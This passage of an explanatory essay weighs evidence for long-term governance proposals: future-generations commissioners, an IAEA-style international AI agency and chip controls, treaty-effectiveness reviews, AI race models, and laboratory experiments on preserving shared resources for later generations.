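Someone also has to act on what the inspectors find. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states and can't shut one down remotely, and states have a mixed record of keeping treaties under such conditions. A remote off-switch for chips would give an agency more power and make the treaty enforceable. But whoever controlled the switch could use it against a rival, so Ansari expects many states to find it unacceptable, which could prevent the treaty's adoption.

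### Why some bodies survive

Even a law that a government adopts and enforces may last only until the next election. Governments on three continents have set up bodies to make politicians think further ahead. The table compares five of these bodies.

| Body | Dates | Powers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment, US | 1974–1995 | Advised Congress on technology | A new Republican majority, keen to cut Congress's own budget, stopped its funding |
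| Sustainable Development Commission, UK | 2000–2011 | Advised, monitored and scrutinised government departments | A new coalition government withdrew its funding as part of wider spending cuts |
| Commission for Future Generations, Israel | 2001–2006 | Could demand information and delay bills | It ended after one commissioner's term; members of parliament objected to its cost and its influence on their work |
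| Commissioner for Future Generations, Hungary | 2008–2012 in its original form | Could suspend administrative orders and seek action from the Constitutional Court | A new constitution merged the separate ombudsmen, and the commissioner became a deputy with weaker powers |
| Future Generations Commissioner, Wales | 2016 onwards | Reviews public bodies and makes recommendations, to which they must publish a response | A second commissioner began a seven-year term in 2023 |

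Bodies with and without strong powers have closed. Israel's commissioner could hold up bills and Hungary's could suspend official orders, and neither office kept these powers for long. The American and British bodies had no such powers and also closed. A founding law is not enough to keep a body open either, since the American, Israeli and Hungarian bodies all had one.

A change of majority fits the record better. The Democrats had controlled the House of Representatives throughout the Office of Technology Assessment's existence until January 1995, and the agency closed that September. The British commission lost its funding within months of the 2010 election. Hungary's opposition won a two-thirds majority the same year and wrote the constitution that demoted the commissioner. In Wales, by contrast, Labour led every government during the office's first decade, so the office's survival is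 weak evidence that it could withstand a hostile government. Five cases can't establish a cause, and those elections also brought pressure to cut spending. Still, an assessor should expect a proposal meant to last forty years to come under several governments that didn't choose it.

The American and British cases also show that opponents may be able to end an institution without repealing any law. Congress left the law that created its technology office in place and stopped funding the office. Secure funding is therefore part of what Caney calls political sustainability. A proposal that makes the commissioner hard to dismiss but relies on an annual grant from the finance ministry protects the office against dismissal, which is less likely than a loss of funding.

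González-Ricoy's further explanation is that the people such offices serve are children or not yet born, so they can't defend the offices at an election. Adults could defend them instead, but they struggle to judge whether the officials are doing a good job. One remedy is to involve civil associations in an office's work, so that some voters would object if it were abolished. González-Ricoy also warns that an institution with poor prospects of survival may be worse than none, because long-term investments have costs that nobody can recover if a later government abandons them.

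### Insulating and constraining devices

The Israeli, Hungarian and Welsh offices are what González-Ricoy calls insulating devices, which protect decisions from electoral pressure by giving authority to unelected officials. An insulating device can be an agency with the final say, such as an independent central bank, or a watchdog that mostly advises and monitors. Constraining devices, such as the locked school fund, leave elected politicians in charge but bind them to rules that are hard to break. They include constitutional duties to future generations, taxes earmarked for a stated purpose, and trust funds.

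Insulating officials from elections is more flexible than fixing a policy in law. A climate agency can change a carbon tax when new research appears, while a rate fixed in law stays wrong until legislators amend it. But voters can't punish insulated officials who drop a long-term commitment, and independence from elections doesn't by itself make officials care about the future (central bankers are an example). A government can give them a narrow mandate and watch them closely, but this takes away much of the freedom that insulation was meant to provide.

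Constraining devices seem to win more public support than insulating devices. In survey experiments that González-Ricoy cites, Jacobs and Matthews found that insulating devices had no observable effect on support for long-term investments, whereas constraining devices did better. This may be because citizens can understand a rule about what a fund may pay for, but have to guess at the motives of unfamiliar officials. However, the experiments measured opinions about proposed investments, and a government may still abandon a popular rule in a budget crisis.

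González-Ricoy considers constraining devices generally more effective and more legitimate, if they are well designed. Near-term targets help because the press can report this year that a target was missed, which it can't do with a goal for 2060. A rule can also adjust automatically to circumstances the government doesn't control. For instance, a law could tie permitted emissions to new findings in climate science, which would keep it up to date without giving ministers an easy excuse to relax it.

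### Hard to repeal, hard to enact

Caney's tension between sustainability and accessibility is greatest for constitutional rules. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. Any thirteen of the fifty states can therefore block either the adoption or the repeal of a clause protecting future generations.

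Which route is better depends on how far ahead the benefit lies. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an ordinary law has a 40 per cent chance of adoption and then an 8 per cent chance of repeal each year, while an amendment has a 5 per cent chance of adoption and a 0.5 per cent chance of repeal each year. The probability that the measure is in force t years after the attempt is:

- Ordinary law: 0.40 × 0.92^t
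- Amendment: 0.05 × 0.995^t

After 20 years the law's figure is higher, at 7.5 per cent against 4.5 for the amendment. The two are equal at about 27 years, and by 40 years the amendment's is higher, at 4.1 per cent against 1.4. On these figures, someone worried about the next two decades should campaign for the law, but the amendment is the better choice for nuclear waste, even though it will probably fail.

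The calculation assumes that the risk of repeal is the same every year, which Hungary's experience contradicts. Changing its constitution required a two-thirds majority in parliament, which was a serious obstacle until a party alliance won two-thirds of the seats with a little over half of the vote. The commissioner's powers then depended on that alliance's goodwill. A high threshold protects a rule only while nobody can reach it, so an assessor has to know the electoral system as well as the constitution.

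Some measures avoid the tension because they gain supporters after adoption who then protect them. The United States created Social Security, its public pension scheme, by ordinary law in 1935. President Roosevelt insisted on payroll contributions so that workers would feel they had earned their pensions and no later politician could scrap them. González-Ricoy mentions a similar idea for climate policy, in which the government gives the proceeds of emissions trading to the poorest households. This approach works only if some of the benefit comes early, so it suits a carbon tax better than a programme to prevent a pandemic in 2070.

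Another way to get a proposal adopted is to spare the people whose votes are needed. The constitutional amendment that limits US presidents to two elected terms exempted the president in office when Congress proposed it. Politicians may similarly accept a long-term spending rule that starts after the next election, but they may then repeal it just before it starts.

### Does this rule out every major reform?

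One objection is that all these judgements take present institutions for granted. By that standard, an assessor would have dismissed the abolition of slavery in the eighteenth century and votes for women in the nineteenth. An assessor who marks proposals down for conflicting with existing interests will always prefer small changes, even when small changes are not enough.

Lawford-Smith's account answers part of the objection. She treats existing institutions as soft constraints, which lower a reform's feasibility rating but can't reduce it to zero, and which people can erode. What someone can do later also depends on what they do now. A person who speaks no Portuguese can't hold a conversation in it today, but can enrol in a class. She asks what a particular agent can do, given how others are likely to act, because counting everything that countries could conceivably do one day would make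 ending world poverty count as feasible. A proposal for a radical reform should therefore specify who takes the first step and how that step makes the next one easier.

Existing arrangements need scrutiny as well. González-Ricoy argues that the burden of proof shouldn't fall only on new institutions, since present policies may also wrong future generations. A one-in-five chance of surviving for thirty years is a weakness in a proposed agency, but the present system may have an even smaller chance of dealing with the problem.

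The historical examples are less encouraging than they look, because people remember the reforms that seemed impossible but succeeded, and forget most of those that failed. The examples are more useful for showing what steps reformers took. In 1787 British abolitionists decided to campaign against the slave trade first and leave slavery for later. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed the law to end slavery in most of the empire in 1833, with £20 million in compensation for slave owners. The payment was morally repugnant, since the enslaved people received nothing, but it weakened opposition from the slave owners, one of the strongest groups against the law.

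Ansari proposes a comparable sequence for AI chips. Governments would begin with domestic rules that use existing tools, then agree on registers of chips and identity checks for cloud customers, and adopt a treaty as the hardware improves. The first steps are feasible, but opponents can anticipate the later ones. Defenders of slavery resisted the ban on the slave trade partly because they expected emancipation to follow, and a state that fears a remote off-switch has a similar reason to refuse a register of its chips.

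## Evidence from historical analogies and similar cases

The history of British abolition can show that a large reform may begin with a small one. Supporters of untried institutions often use history to make a stronger claim, that a new institution would work because a similar one did. This argument is only as good as the reasons for thinking that whatever made the old institution work would be present again.

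A surface likeness between two cases is not a reason to expect the same outcome. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and they largely did so. Ten years later, industrial countries agreed in the Kyoto Protocol to cut their greenhouse gases, but world emissions kept rising. Both treaties deal with invisible gases that slowly harm everyone. But a small number of companies made most of the ozone-damaging chemicals, they could develop substitutes, and members of the treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Greenhouse gases come from almost everything people do with energy, and Kyoto's members had no similar way to put pressure on countries outside the treaty. Someone who knew in 1997 why Montreal was working would have expected much less from Kyoto.

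### Testing an analogy

An assessor can test an analogy in six steps:

1. State which claim the past case supports: that governments would adopt the proposal, that people would comply with it, or that it would reduce the harm.
2. Check that the old measure itself made a difference.
3. List the causes and support factors (the conditions the measure needed) that did the work, including those outside the institution.
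4. Look for each of them in the new case. If one is missing, ask whether something else could do the same job.
5. Look for features of the new case that had no counterpart in the old one and could defeat the remedy.
6. Look for similar schemes that failed, and find out whether they had the same advantages.

The number of resemblances matters very little, because one missing condition can outweigh all of them. The sixth step guards against people's tendency to remember only the past reforms that succeeded.

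### An atomic agency for AI

Politicians often compare AI with nuclear technology. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported one such comparison in September. The next day, in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international body that inspects chemical weapons sites, argued that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now govern AI. In November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked states to agree by next year on a framework for AI risks with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

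*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a possible International AI Agency that would set safety standards for the largest AI systems, monitor compliance, and help members share research and benefits. It would grow in stages, starting with the tests that national AI safety institutes run and ending with inspections of data centres. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips.

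The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency together with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. A UN conference approved the agency's statute in 1956, and the treaty later expanded the agency's mandate (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). Belfield wants governments to be confident that nobody is training a dangerous AI system in secret, so the most relevant part of the nuclear record is how well inspectors detected violations and whether detecting them stopped anyone.

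Some critics say the nuclear agency failed. Belfield replies that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building agreement on standards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring compliance. Only the monitoring bears directly on secret AI training, and its record is mixed. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed its secret weapons programme. The agency's members agreed on stronger inspection powers in 1997, forty years after it began work.

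The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts four states that have acquired nuclear weapons since 1968: India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. But sceptics think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had little to do with the difference. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* sets out their argument that states joined because they did not want the bomb anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that 170 of 180 members never wanted one. Even if the treaty failed to stop any of the other ten, 94 per cent of members would still have kept their promise. Statistical studies have tried to separate the treaty's effect from the members' intentions, but CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that their results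 differ. The track record used to support the AI agency is therefore in dispute.

Pressure from outside the agency may also deserve part of the credit. In a discussion of Nicholas Miller's book on American policy against the spread of nuclear weapons, published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, reviewers agreed that US sanctions had been effective. One took the book to imply that there would otherwise be far more than nine nuclear powers. If they are right, a new body modeled on the agency would need a powerful state prepared to punish violators.

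The table applies the third and fourth steps to Belfield's proposal.

| What helped in the nuclear case | Is it present for AI? |
|---|---|
| Few suppliers: each controlled item has 6 to 59 makers worldwide | Yes, even more so: many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three companies |
| Material that inspectors can measure and trace | Partly: they can count chips, but chips give off no radiation |
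| Wide agreement about the danger after Hiroshima | Not so far |
| Penalties from outside the agency | Possibly, if the states that control the chip supply agree to refuse sales |
| A benefit for members, in the form of civil nuclear technology | Probably, in the form of chips and shared research |
| Decades in which to strengthen inspections | Doubtful if AI keeps improving quickly |

The second row concerns the objection that software is intangible. Belfield accepts that a trained model is software, but points out that training one takes enormous amounts of equipment and power. If past trends continue, a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computation as the one for GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. Inspectors could hardly overlook such a run, because it would need tens of millions of top-end chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as the largest nuclear power plants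 produce.

This is a good answer for the largest training runs. It rests on Belfield's stated assumption that progress will continue to depend on computing power, and Belfield concedes that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case for the agency. It also doesn't cover what happens after training. Nuclear inspectors can notice missing plutonium by comparing a plant's records with the material on site, but a thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reports that Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, called an AI version of the agency unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control. He may have had something like this copying problem in mind.

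Another objection is that states do not agree about the risk. Belfield answers that the main powers already agree that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that testing will show how serious the threat is. But agreement that a technology is dangerous need not lead to restraint. In 1945 the Soviet government understood how dangerous the atomic bomb was and hurried to build one.

Test results may not settle the matter either. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's point that a model that answers biology questions correctly can't necessarily help a beginner make a weapon. AI companies are also still divided. According to The Brussels Times, executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

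Belfield notes that the nuclear agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and became extensive later. This suggests that a weak agency can develop considerably, but perhaps not quickly enough to be of much use if the dangerous systems arrive in its first ten years.

### A nuclear plan that nobody adopted

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for nuclear control to the United Nations. An international authority would control uranium from the mine onwards and carry out all dangerous nuclear activities itself. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan was never adopted.

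The Baruch Plan is evidence only about whether governance proposals get adopted. The authority it proposed was never created, so nobody knows whether it could have kept control of the world's uranium.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and reports two accounts of why the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, fears about sovereignty, too much secrecy, and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They argue that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from keeping nuclear weapons from other countries.

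If the plan's terms were the problem, a fairer plan might have succeeded in 1946, but if the tension was the problem, no plan would have succeeded, and proposers should wait for relations to improve. A single case can't show which account is right, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn about drawing conclusions from a sample of one.

States and companies would give up less under Belfield's agency than under the Baruch Plan, because they would keep their own laboratories. The rest of the package is closer to the Baruch Plan, since it includes a project led by the United States and its allies to train the most advanced systems and relies on their control of the chip supply. The Chinese government could easily see this the way Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan. Access to chips gives China a reason to join that the Soviet Union did not have, but only until China can make equally good chips itself.

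### What an imperfect analogy is good for

Most of the works that Hatz reviewed accept that AI and nuclear technology differ greatly. Hatz argues that critics overlook several uses of the comparison that don't require the two to be much alike. People can use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to warn others about past mistakes, and to make ambitious ideas respectable, since serious people once proposed international control of the atom.

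Concepts and ambition drawn from historical cases can help someone design a proposal, but neither makes it more likely to work. For a case to serve as a warning, it must resemble the proposal more closely than Hatz suggests. The Baruch Plan counts against a chip agreement only if the reasons for the Soviet refusal would also lead China to refuse. Hatz is right that we can also learn from differences between cases. If nuclear inspections work because uranium is traceable, AI inspectors will need another method. This removes one reason for confidence in the agency, but doesn't show that it would fail.

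Some writers try to make up for the weakness of each analogy by using several. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system for stopping AI training above a set amount of computation. It draws on the nuclear regime, the ban on chemical weapons and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which exporting states coordinate controls on sensitive goods. The system would combine limits built into the hardware, tracking of chips, and legal rules, which the paper compares to the legs of a tripod that falls over if one is missing. The precedents offer experience with tracking and legal rules, but none of them relied on equipment that stops working above a limit. Since the system needs all three parts, good precedents for two of them can't make up for the lack of one for the third.

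### Starting from many cases

An assessor can make a starting estimate of an untried proposal's chance of success from how often similar proposals have succeeded, rather than from an in-depth study of one past case. These similar past cases are called a reference class. The assessor then raises or lowers the estimate based on the particulars of the proposal.

For international agreements, the broadest evidence comes from a review of treaty evaluations that Steven Hoffman and colleagues published in PNAS in 2022. They looked for every quantitative study of the effects of treaties between more than two countries, found 224, and converted the results to a common statistical scale. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall, and some may have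 done harm. Hoffman and his co-author Mathieu Poirier summarise the review for policy-makers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, and Poirier answers "Not really" to the title question of Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

The study also compared four ways of holding members to account: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency, and enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Inspection is a form of oversight, so without the power to withhold chips, the AI agency would resemble the treaties that did badly.

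But the evidence on enforcement is thin. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties in the review had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental treaties. None of the 28 treaties in the other four fields did. Outside trade and finance, the finding therefore depends on two environmental treaties and no security treaties. Even if only one in three such treaties succeeded, two chosen at random would both succeed one time in nine. Governments may also accept sanctions mainly in agreements they already intend to keep, in which case enforcement would be correlated with success without causing it.

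The review may also not represent treaties in general. It covers 53 of more than 250,000, and researchers study the ones whose results they can measure, which is easier for trade than for the prevention of war. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may appear ineffective only because nobody has studied them rigorously enough.

The review's worst result, which linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, needs particular care. Every UN member except the United States has joined the convention, so researchers have almost no non-members to compare with members. They can compare countries that joined earlier with those that joined later, but the early members may have differed in other ways.

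These patterns are more credible because the team planned the comparisons before seeing the results. Its published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed comparisons by field, enforcement and number of countries involved.

### Which class does the AI agency belong to?

The AI agency fits several reference classes, and they give different starting estimates.

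| Reference class | Record | Starting estimate for the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated treaties outside trade and finance | 33 treaties with no measurable effect overall | Poor |
| The same, with enforcement | Better results, from two treaties | Hopeful but very uncertain |
| Treaties negotiated among fewer countries | Apparently better than those from large forums | Better if a few chip-making states begin alone |
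| Trade and finance treaties | Consistently the intended effects | Good, if the agency really belongs here |
| Agreements to stop the spread of nuclear weapons | Few new nuclear powers, for disputed reasons | Moderate |

A supporter could put the Secure Chips Agreement in the fourth row because it regulates trade, but its incentives are the opposite of those in most trade agreements. Those agreements usually let members sell more, whereas this one would require companies to turn customers away.

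Similar incentives are probably a better basis for choosing comparison cases than similar subjects. Two of the largest intended effects in the evaluations of social outcomes came from a trade agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which Poirier and Hoffman associate with less child labour and easier migration. Hoffman and John-Arne Røttingen proposed three conditions for agreements with social aims: compliance serves the participants' own interests, institutions promote compliance or penalise violations, and strong groups campaign for the agreement.

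*Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* uses these conditions to explain why a voluntary code on hiring health workers from abroad achieved so little. Four years after the code was adopted, most interviewees in four rich countries reported no significant policy change because of it. An assessor could sort past agreements by these conditions and place the AI agency among them. The agency would meet the first condition for countries that need foreign chips and the second by design, while the third depends on campaigns that may not last.

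Choosing more similar cases also leaves fewer of them. The best protection against picking a class of cases because it gives a convenient answer is to try several classes and report all the results. The choice matters little if the results agree. Here they range from poor to good, so the starting estimate is weak and the assessor must judge the proposal mostly by its mechanism.

### Borrowed support for a futures assembly

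Many domestic proposals also rely on evidence from similar cases. John and MacAskill propose a futures assembly, a permanent body of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens who would advise the government on behalf of future generations. Members would serve for about two years on a salary like a legislator's, consult experts, and ideally choose their own topics. No government had created such a body when they wrote. Much of their evidence comes from ordinary citizens' assemblies, which are usually temporary and mostly discuss the problems of people alive today.

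The main example is Ireland's citizens' assembly of 2016, which had 100 members. Its work led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion, and substantially shaped the country's Climate Action Plan. The UK's parliamentary committees have also used such assemblies, including one with 110 members on how to reach net zero emissions by 2050.

Some of this transfers easily to a futures assembly. Members chosen by lot don't have to win elections or raise campaign money, whatever the topic. John and MacAskill also cite research finding that discussion among ordinary citizens reduced partisan division. A futures assembly would ask the same kind of people to hold much the same kind of discussion, so there is good reason to expect a similar effect, at least at first.

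The Irish evidence about influence applies less well to a futures assembly. The Irish parliament chose its assembly's questions, and many politicians welcomed help with abortion because the issue was dangerous to them. A referendum was the obvious next step. A futures assembly that chose its own topics might answer questions that nobody in government had asked. John and MacAskill expect that governments would put their reputations at some risk by ignoring its advice. The French case suggests that governments may accept that risk. President Macron promised to pass on nearly all of the 149 proposals from a citizens' convention on climate without altering them, but the government and parliament then weakened or dropped many.

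The terms of service could also change who takes part. Irish members met at weekends and kept their jobs. Many people could not leave work for two years, even on a good salary, so the assembly would be less representative of the public. This matters because John and MacAskill base the assembly's authority on how well it represents the public. Longer terms would also give lobbyists more time to get to know the members.

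Ireland's experience also does not show whether citizens would put the interests of future people first if asked to. For this, John and MacAskill rely instead on research into proxy voting and how institutions shape behaviour.

In 2019 the German-speaking community of Belgium set up a closer precedent for the permanent part of the design, a standing council of randomly chosen citizens. The council sets the topics for temporary assemblies, and the regional parliament has to respond to the assemblies' recommendations. Researchers can use its experience to see whether interest in such a body lasts. But the community has fewer than 80,000 people, and the council has no special duty to future generations.

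Citizens' assemblies are the wrong reference class for judging whether an advisory reform would survive. Ireland's assembly, for example, had an end date from the start, so it was never at risk of repeal. Permanent advisory bodies are a better comparison. John and MacAskill expect advisory reforms to be safer from repeal than powerful offices like the Hungarian and Israeli commissioners, but some permanent advisory bodies have closed too. The American Office of Technology Assessment closed in 1995, even though 91 per cent of congressional staff had rated its reports useful or very useful in a 1990 study that John and MacAskill cite.

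## Evidence from models and laboratory experiments

The American technology office closed in 1995 amid both a change of majority and a drive for savings, and nobody can observe what would have happened with only one of the two. Researchers who want to separate causes can build a simpler case, either as a formal model or in a laboratory with paid volunteers. A formal model is a set of assumptions precise enough to calculate what follows from them. It adds no facts about the world, but working through one can show that a conclusion depends on an unnoticed assumption, or that a measure everyone expects to help would do harm in some conditions. The assessor then knows to find out whether that assumption holds or those conditions exist.

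### A race in which knowledge can be dangerous

Many proposals would make AI developers disclose more about what their systems can do. This sounds safer, but Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model in which it can make disaster more likely. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and μ.
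- Each team chooses a level of precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The larger μ is, the more ability matters compared with cutting corners.
- The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.
- If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. The enmity e runs from 0, where teams don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

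Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, even its own, so all choose the same level of precaution, s. A team that lowers its level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en). If this value exceeds 1, every team takes complete precautions.

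Now suppose that everyone knows everything, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by taking fewer precautions than the leader by more than Δ, so its AI would work with a probability of at most s − Δ. Accepting defeat is worth (1 − e)s to the runner-up. The leader can therefore take precautions of up to Δ/e without tempting the runner-up to overtake. If the two are almost level, the leader takes hardly any precautions.

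The case where each team knows only its own capability falls in between, and in that case weak teams take the biggest risks. The table applies the formulas to two teams.

| Chance of disaster with two teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, ability matters more (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, ability matters less (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

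Ignorance is always safest in this model, but no policy can stop a company from knowing its own capabilities. A disclosure rule would move teams from the middle column to the last one, which raises the danger in the first row and lowers it in the second. Armstrong and colleagues point out this exception, but readers who remember only that information is dangerous will miss it.

### What later models changed

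In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. State 1 beats state 2 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))), where k is a state's capability minus its precautions and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 73 per cent chance of winning when m is 2 and over 99 per cent when m is 10. In this model, rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut their precautions drastically when they learn that they are close. Public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when m is high.

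The teams in both models choose once and can't respond to each other. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model firms that can. In their *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. If each sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If detection is slow enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. But faster detection doesn't always help. When each firm is moderately confident that its rival is rational, faster detection can reduce what a firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first. In their *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again, and restraint is harder to sustain if they can hide new capabilities until release.

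The old and new results concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how capable their rivals are before making a single choice, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms learn what their rivals are doing while they can still respond. A rule requiring companies to promptly report a pause in training therefore has better support than a public ranking of their capabilities. In practice, reporting one kind of information will often reveal some of the other.

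Other models show that the direction of an effect can depend on a quantity few people would think to measure. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but makes its arrival more or less dangerous depending on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries, much like the bargain an international AI agency would offer. The pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, but when the prize is large this depends on how far ahead the leader is.

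Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the effect of the White House Accord. In the model, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable, and bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. The accord would not slow this race, because audits leave each lab's gain from speeding up unchanged. Anyone who disagrees would need to identify which assumption is wrong. For instance, they might argue that auditors could delay a release, which would make speed less rewarding.

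Gan's numbers are less credible than the argument. In the model, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, while under a common limit they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1 per cent. But the 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan calls them illustrative. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into this research, and attributes to competition whatever the other motives in the model can't explain. If real labs move fast because their leaders think the danger is small, this method would still attribute their speed to competition.

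### Do people race as the models predict?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played an online race game in pairs. In each round, a safe move advanced a player by one step, while an unsafe move advanced them by one and a half and brought a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and the player in front at the end won a prize. But the winner could lose everything, with a probability equal to their share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Under the 60 per cent maximum, a winner who had played unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

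The researchers also modelled a population in which successful strategies spread. At its main settings, the model predicted that 98 per cent of moves would be unsafe under the 60 per cent maximum and 2 per cent under the 90 per cent maximum (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). Real players behaved much the same under both. The model matched the players better only after Fernández Domingos and Han added a good deal of random behaviour, in amounts chosen to fit the data.

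Players were more likely to make an unsafe move after their rival had made one. They also tended to take more risks when they were behind. If these patterns hold, a rule that lets a company see its rival being careful may improve safety more than a heavier penalty would. But the researchers found the patterns by exploring the data after their planned hypotheses had failed, so someone should test them again. Also, an unsafe move in the game put only the player who made it at risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm the losers of the race too.

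### Voting to save a shared resource

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment about duties to future people. Five players, called a generation, share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. The pool refills for five new players if the group takes 50 units or fewer in total; otherwise, all later generations get nothing. After each generation there is an 80 per cent chance of another.

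When players decided individually, 68 per cent took no more than their fair share of 10 units. Even so, only 4 of the 18 pools that continued to a second generation survived the first, and none was left for the fourth. In another 20 games, each player voted on how much to take, and everyone received the median of the five votes. All 20 pools lasted until their games ended.

A simple calculation shows why the vote was so effective. Suppose that fair players take exactly 10 units and greedy ones 20. Without a vote, a single greedy player ruins the pool, so all five must be fair. If each player has a 68 per cent chance of being fair, that happens only 15 per cent of the time (0.68⁵). With a vote, three fair players are enough, and the chance of at least three is 81 per cent. The vote also raised the proportion of fair players to 88 per cent, probably by reassuring people that others would not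 exploit their restraint. At that proportion, the chance of at least three is nearly 99 per cent.

The vote had to bind everyone to work well. In a third version of the game, it bound only three of the five players, and the other two could take as much as they liked. When Hauser and colleagues simulated longer games from the players' actual choices, 1.5 per cent of pools survived 15 generations under this partial vote, compared with 84 per cent when the vote bound everyone. They compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol.

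The experiment is good evidence that a majority willing to hold back can restrain a greedy minority, which is one step in a proposal such as a binding catch limit for a fishery. It is weaker evidence for giving voters more say in an existing democracy, since citizens there already vote and short-termism persists. The players knew exactly how much they could safely take. No company paid experts to dispute the limit or lobbied players to ignore it, and no generation could abolish the vote. Players gave up little by holding back, and their successors were other players in the same experiment, not people a century away. When the researchers lowered the safe total, so that players had to give up more, a pool's chance of survival fell by about 15 percentage points for every ten units.

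### Speaking for people who are not in the room

Voting protects the future only if most voters already care about it. In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) tested whether a representative of future generations could help when most voters don't. They put 180 Japanese students into groups of three, which played one after another in chains of five. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two options and agree how to divide the money. For the first group in a chain, option A paid 3,600 yen and option B paid 2,700. Choosing A cut both of the next group's options by 900 yen, while choosing B left them unchanged. In seven of the twelve chains, one member of each group was told to negotiate for later groups, but was paid from the present group's money like the other members.

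Groups with a representative chose the sustainable option 60 per cent of the time (21 of 35), compared with 28 per cent for groups without one (7 of 25). The representative's own vote doesn't fully explain the difference, because 54 per cent of the ordinary members in those groups whose final opinion was clear also favoured the sustainable option, against 28 per cent of members in groups without a representative.

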